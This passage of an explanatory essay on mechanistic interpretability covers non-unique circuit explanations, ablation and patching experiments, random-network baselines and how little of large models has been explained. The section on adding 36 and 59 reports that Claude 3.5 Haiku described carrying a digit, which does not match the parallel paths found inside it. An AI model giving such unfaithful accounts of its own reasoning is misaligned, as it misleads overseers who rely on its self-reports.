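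The problem must arise partly because XOR has only four different inputs, which provide little evidence against a wrong interpretation. But Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. They admit that language models may be different, but say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why it would.

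Another reply is that some of these explanations may be true together, because a network can contain several circuits that are each enough to produce the answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes such redundancy as the main difficulty for methods that intervene on a network's parts. Redundancy would allow many of the 85 circuits to be correct explanations, provided nobody claims that one of them is the only mechanism, but it wouldn't reconcile two incompatible interpretations of the same neuron.

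Explanations of a network that agree on every test run so far may disagree on the next one, and people who want to control the network need to know which is right. Méloux and colleagues take seriously the view that uniqueness doesn't matter as long as an explanation helps people predict and control the network. They compare this with physics, where two formulations of mechanics use different basic quantities and make the same predictions. But those formulations are a special case because they agree about every possible experiment.

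Stricter tests would help. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out, and they found that preferring the simplest circuit wasn't enough to single one out. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) similarly treats a causal match between algorithm and network as necessary but not sufficient for a valid interpretation.

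### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, then asked the model how it got its answer. To trace the steps, they replaced parts of the model with more readable parts that imitate them, then tested the resulting account by changing activations in the original model.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and finds two paths working side by side. One estimates the size of the sum and puts it near 92. The other works out only the last digit, using the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together these give the answer, because 95 is the only number ending in 5 within five of 92. When the model was asked how it had done the sum, its explanation was that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried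 the 1 and then added the tens.

This is how children learn to add at school, and it gives 95, but it doesn't match what the researchers found inside the model. That is probably because the model learned to describe addition from texts in which people explain it, but learned to add by being corrected when its predictions were wrong. The training didn't require the description to match the method.

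The finding depends on accurate tracing, which is better at finding paths than at ruling them out, so a carrying step could have been missed. But the account of the last digit also fit new material. The same internal feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was active in a list of references, just before the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. The model's own explanation about carrying the 1 gives no reason to expect the feature to be active there.

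### Changing a part

The most direct way to test whether a proposed part does anything is to change it and see what happens. The company Goodfire did this with Qwen3-32B, a model that answered "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*. When Goodfire removed 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba" instead, and the probability of "Scar" fell to 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left that probability at 0.91.

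Setting neurons to zero can show that a model needs them without showing that they distinguish one answer from another, as Yavuz (2026) found in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*. He studied smaller models, and in one of them selected 12 neurons that mattered for answering questions about capital cities. Setting these neurons to zero cut the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But when he gave the selected neurons their values from questions about other capitals, almost nothing changed, because those values were nearly the same for every question. The model needed these neurons as a calculator needs its battery, which is necessary for multiplying 7 by 8 but doesn't contain the answer.

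In a second experiment, Yavuz used two-step questions like the riddle, where a model has to get from *The Lion King* to Simba and from Simba to Scar. He copied the activations of 12 neurons from a question whose answer was the intermediate step. In 28 of 32 cases this made the model prefer the intermediate step, and random neurons never had that effect. He then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. A single neuron was enough in eight of the 28 cases, and in 17 of the 28, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer.

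These separate subsets were more common when the model's answer was less certain, though he chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results. Activations copied from unrelated questions also removed most of the right answer's lead, so part of the effect came from disrupting the model rather than from supplying "Simba". He tested only models with fewer than two billion weights, so his results may not hold for larger ones. He recommends comparing the effect of removing a part with the effect of giving it a value from a similar question. This control is easy to run and would improve experiments on models of any size.

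### Random networks and repeated analyses

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found apparent brain activity related to the people's emotions. They had run so many comparisons that some were bound to show an effect by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes similar results from networks that have learned nothing. In one, researchers gave film reviews to a language model with random weights and trained a simple classifier on its activations. The classifier distinguished favourable from unfavourable reviews better than chance, so success at this task doesn't show that a model has learned about opinions.

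The remedy is to apply the same method to a randomized copy of the network and see how much better the trained one does. For classifiers of this kind, the comparison removes some false discoveries and makes many of the others look much smaller. The paper calls this "a low bar". The comparison can expose a method that finds mechanisms everywhere, but it can't show which of two mechanisms a trained network uses if both pass easily, as the clock and the pizza would.

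Researchers can also repeat an analysis to see whether they get the same mechanism. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that circuits found in one model with different samples of data may have little in common. The paper notes that this instability would be expected if several circuits fit equally well, but that too little data could also cause it. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that claims about circuits change when researchers make different but equally defensible choices in their analysis. These differences would be harmless if the circuits were different descriptions of the same computation, as other work has suggested, but the paper tested this and found that its circuits were not interchangeable.

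### How much of a large model anyone can explain

Lindsey and colleagues said that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, it captured only part of the computation, and analyzing a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours of human work. The model they studied was one of Anthropic's smaller ones at the time.

Larger models also contain redundant circuits, which allow several explanations of the same behavior. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a study of Llama-2 7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, in which several circuits produced the same answer simultaneously while the model reasoned step by step. An explanation that named only one of them could pass a test of whether that circuit is enough to produce the answer and still be wrong about what would happen if someone removed it.

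Nobody has given a tested mechanistic account of most of what a current large language model does. Researchers have partial accounts of particular behaviours, such as adding two-digit numbers, and the best of these have held up when researchers changed the parts they name. Williams and colleagues list how to divide such models into parts as an open problem.
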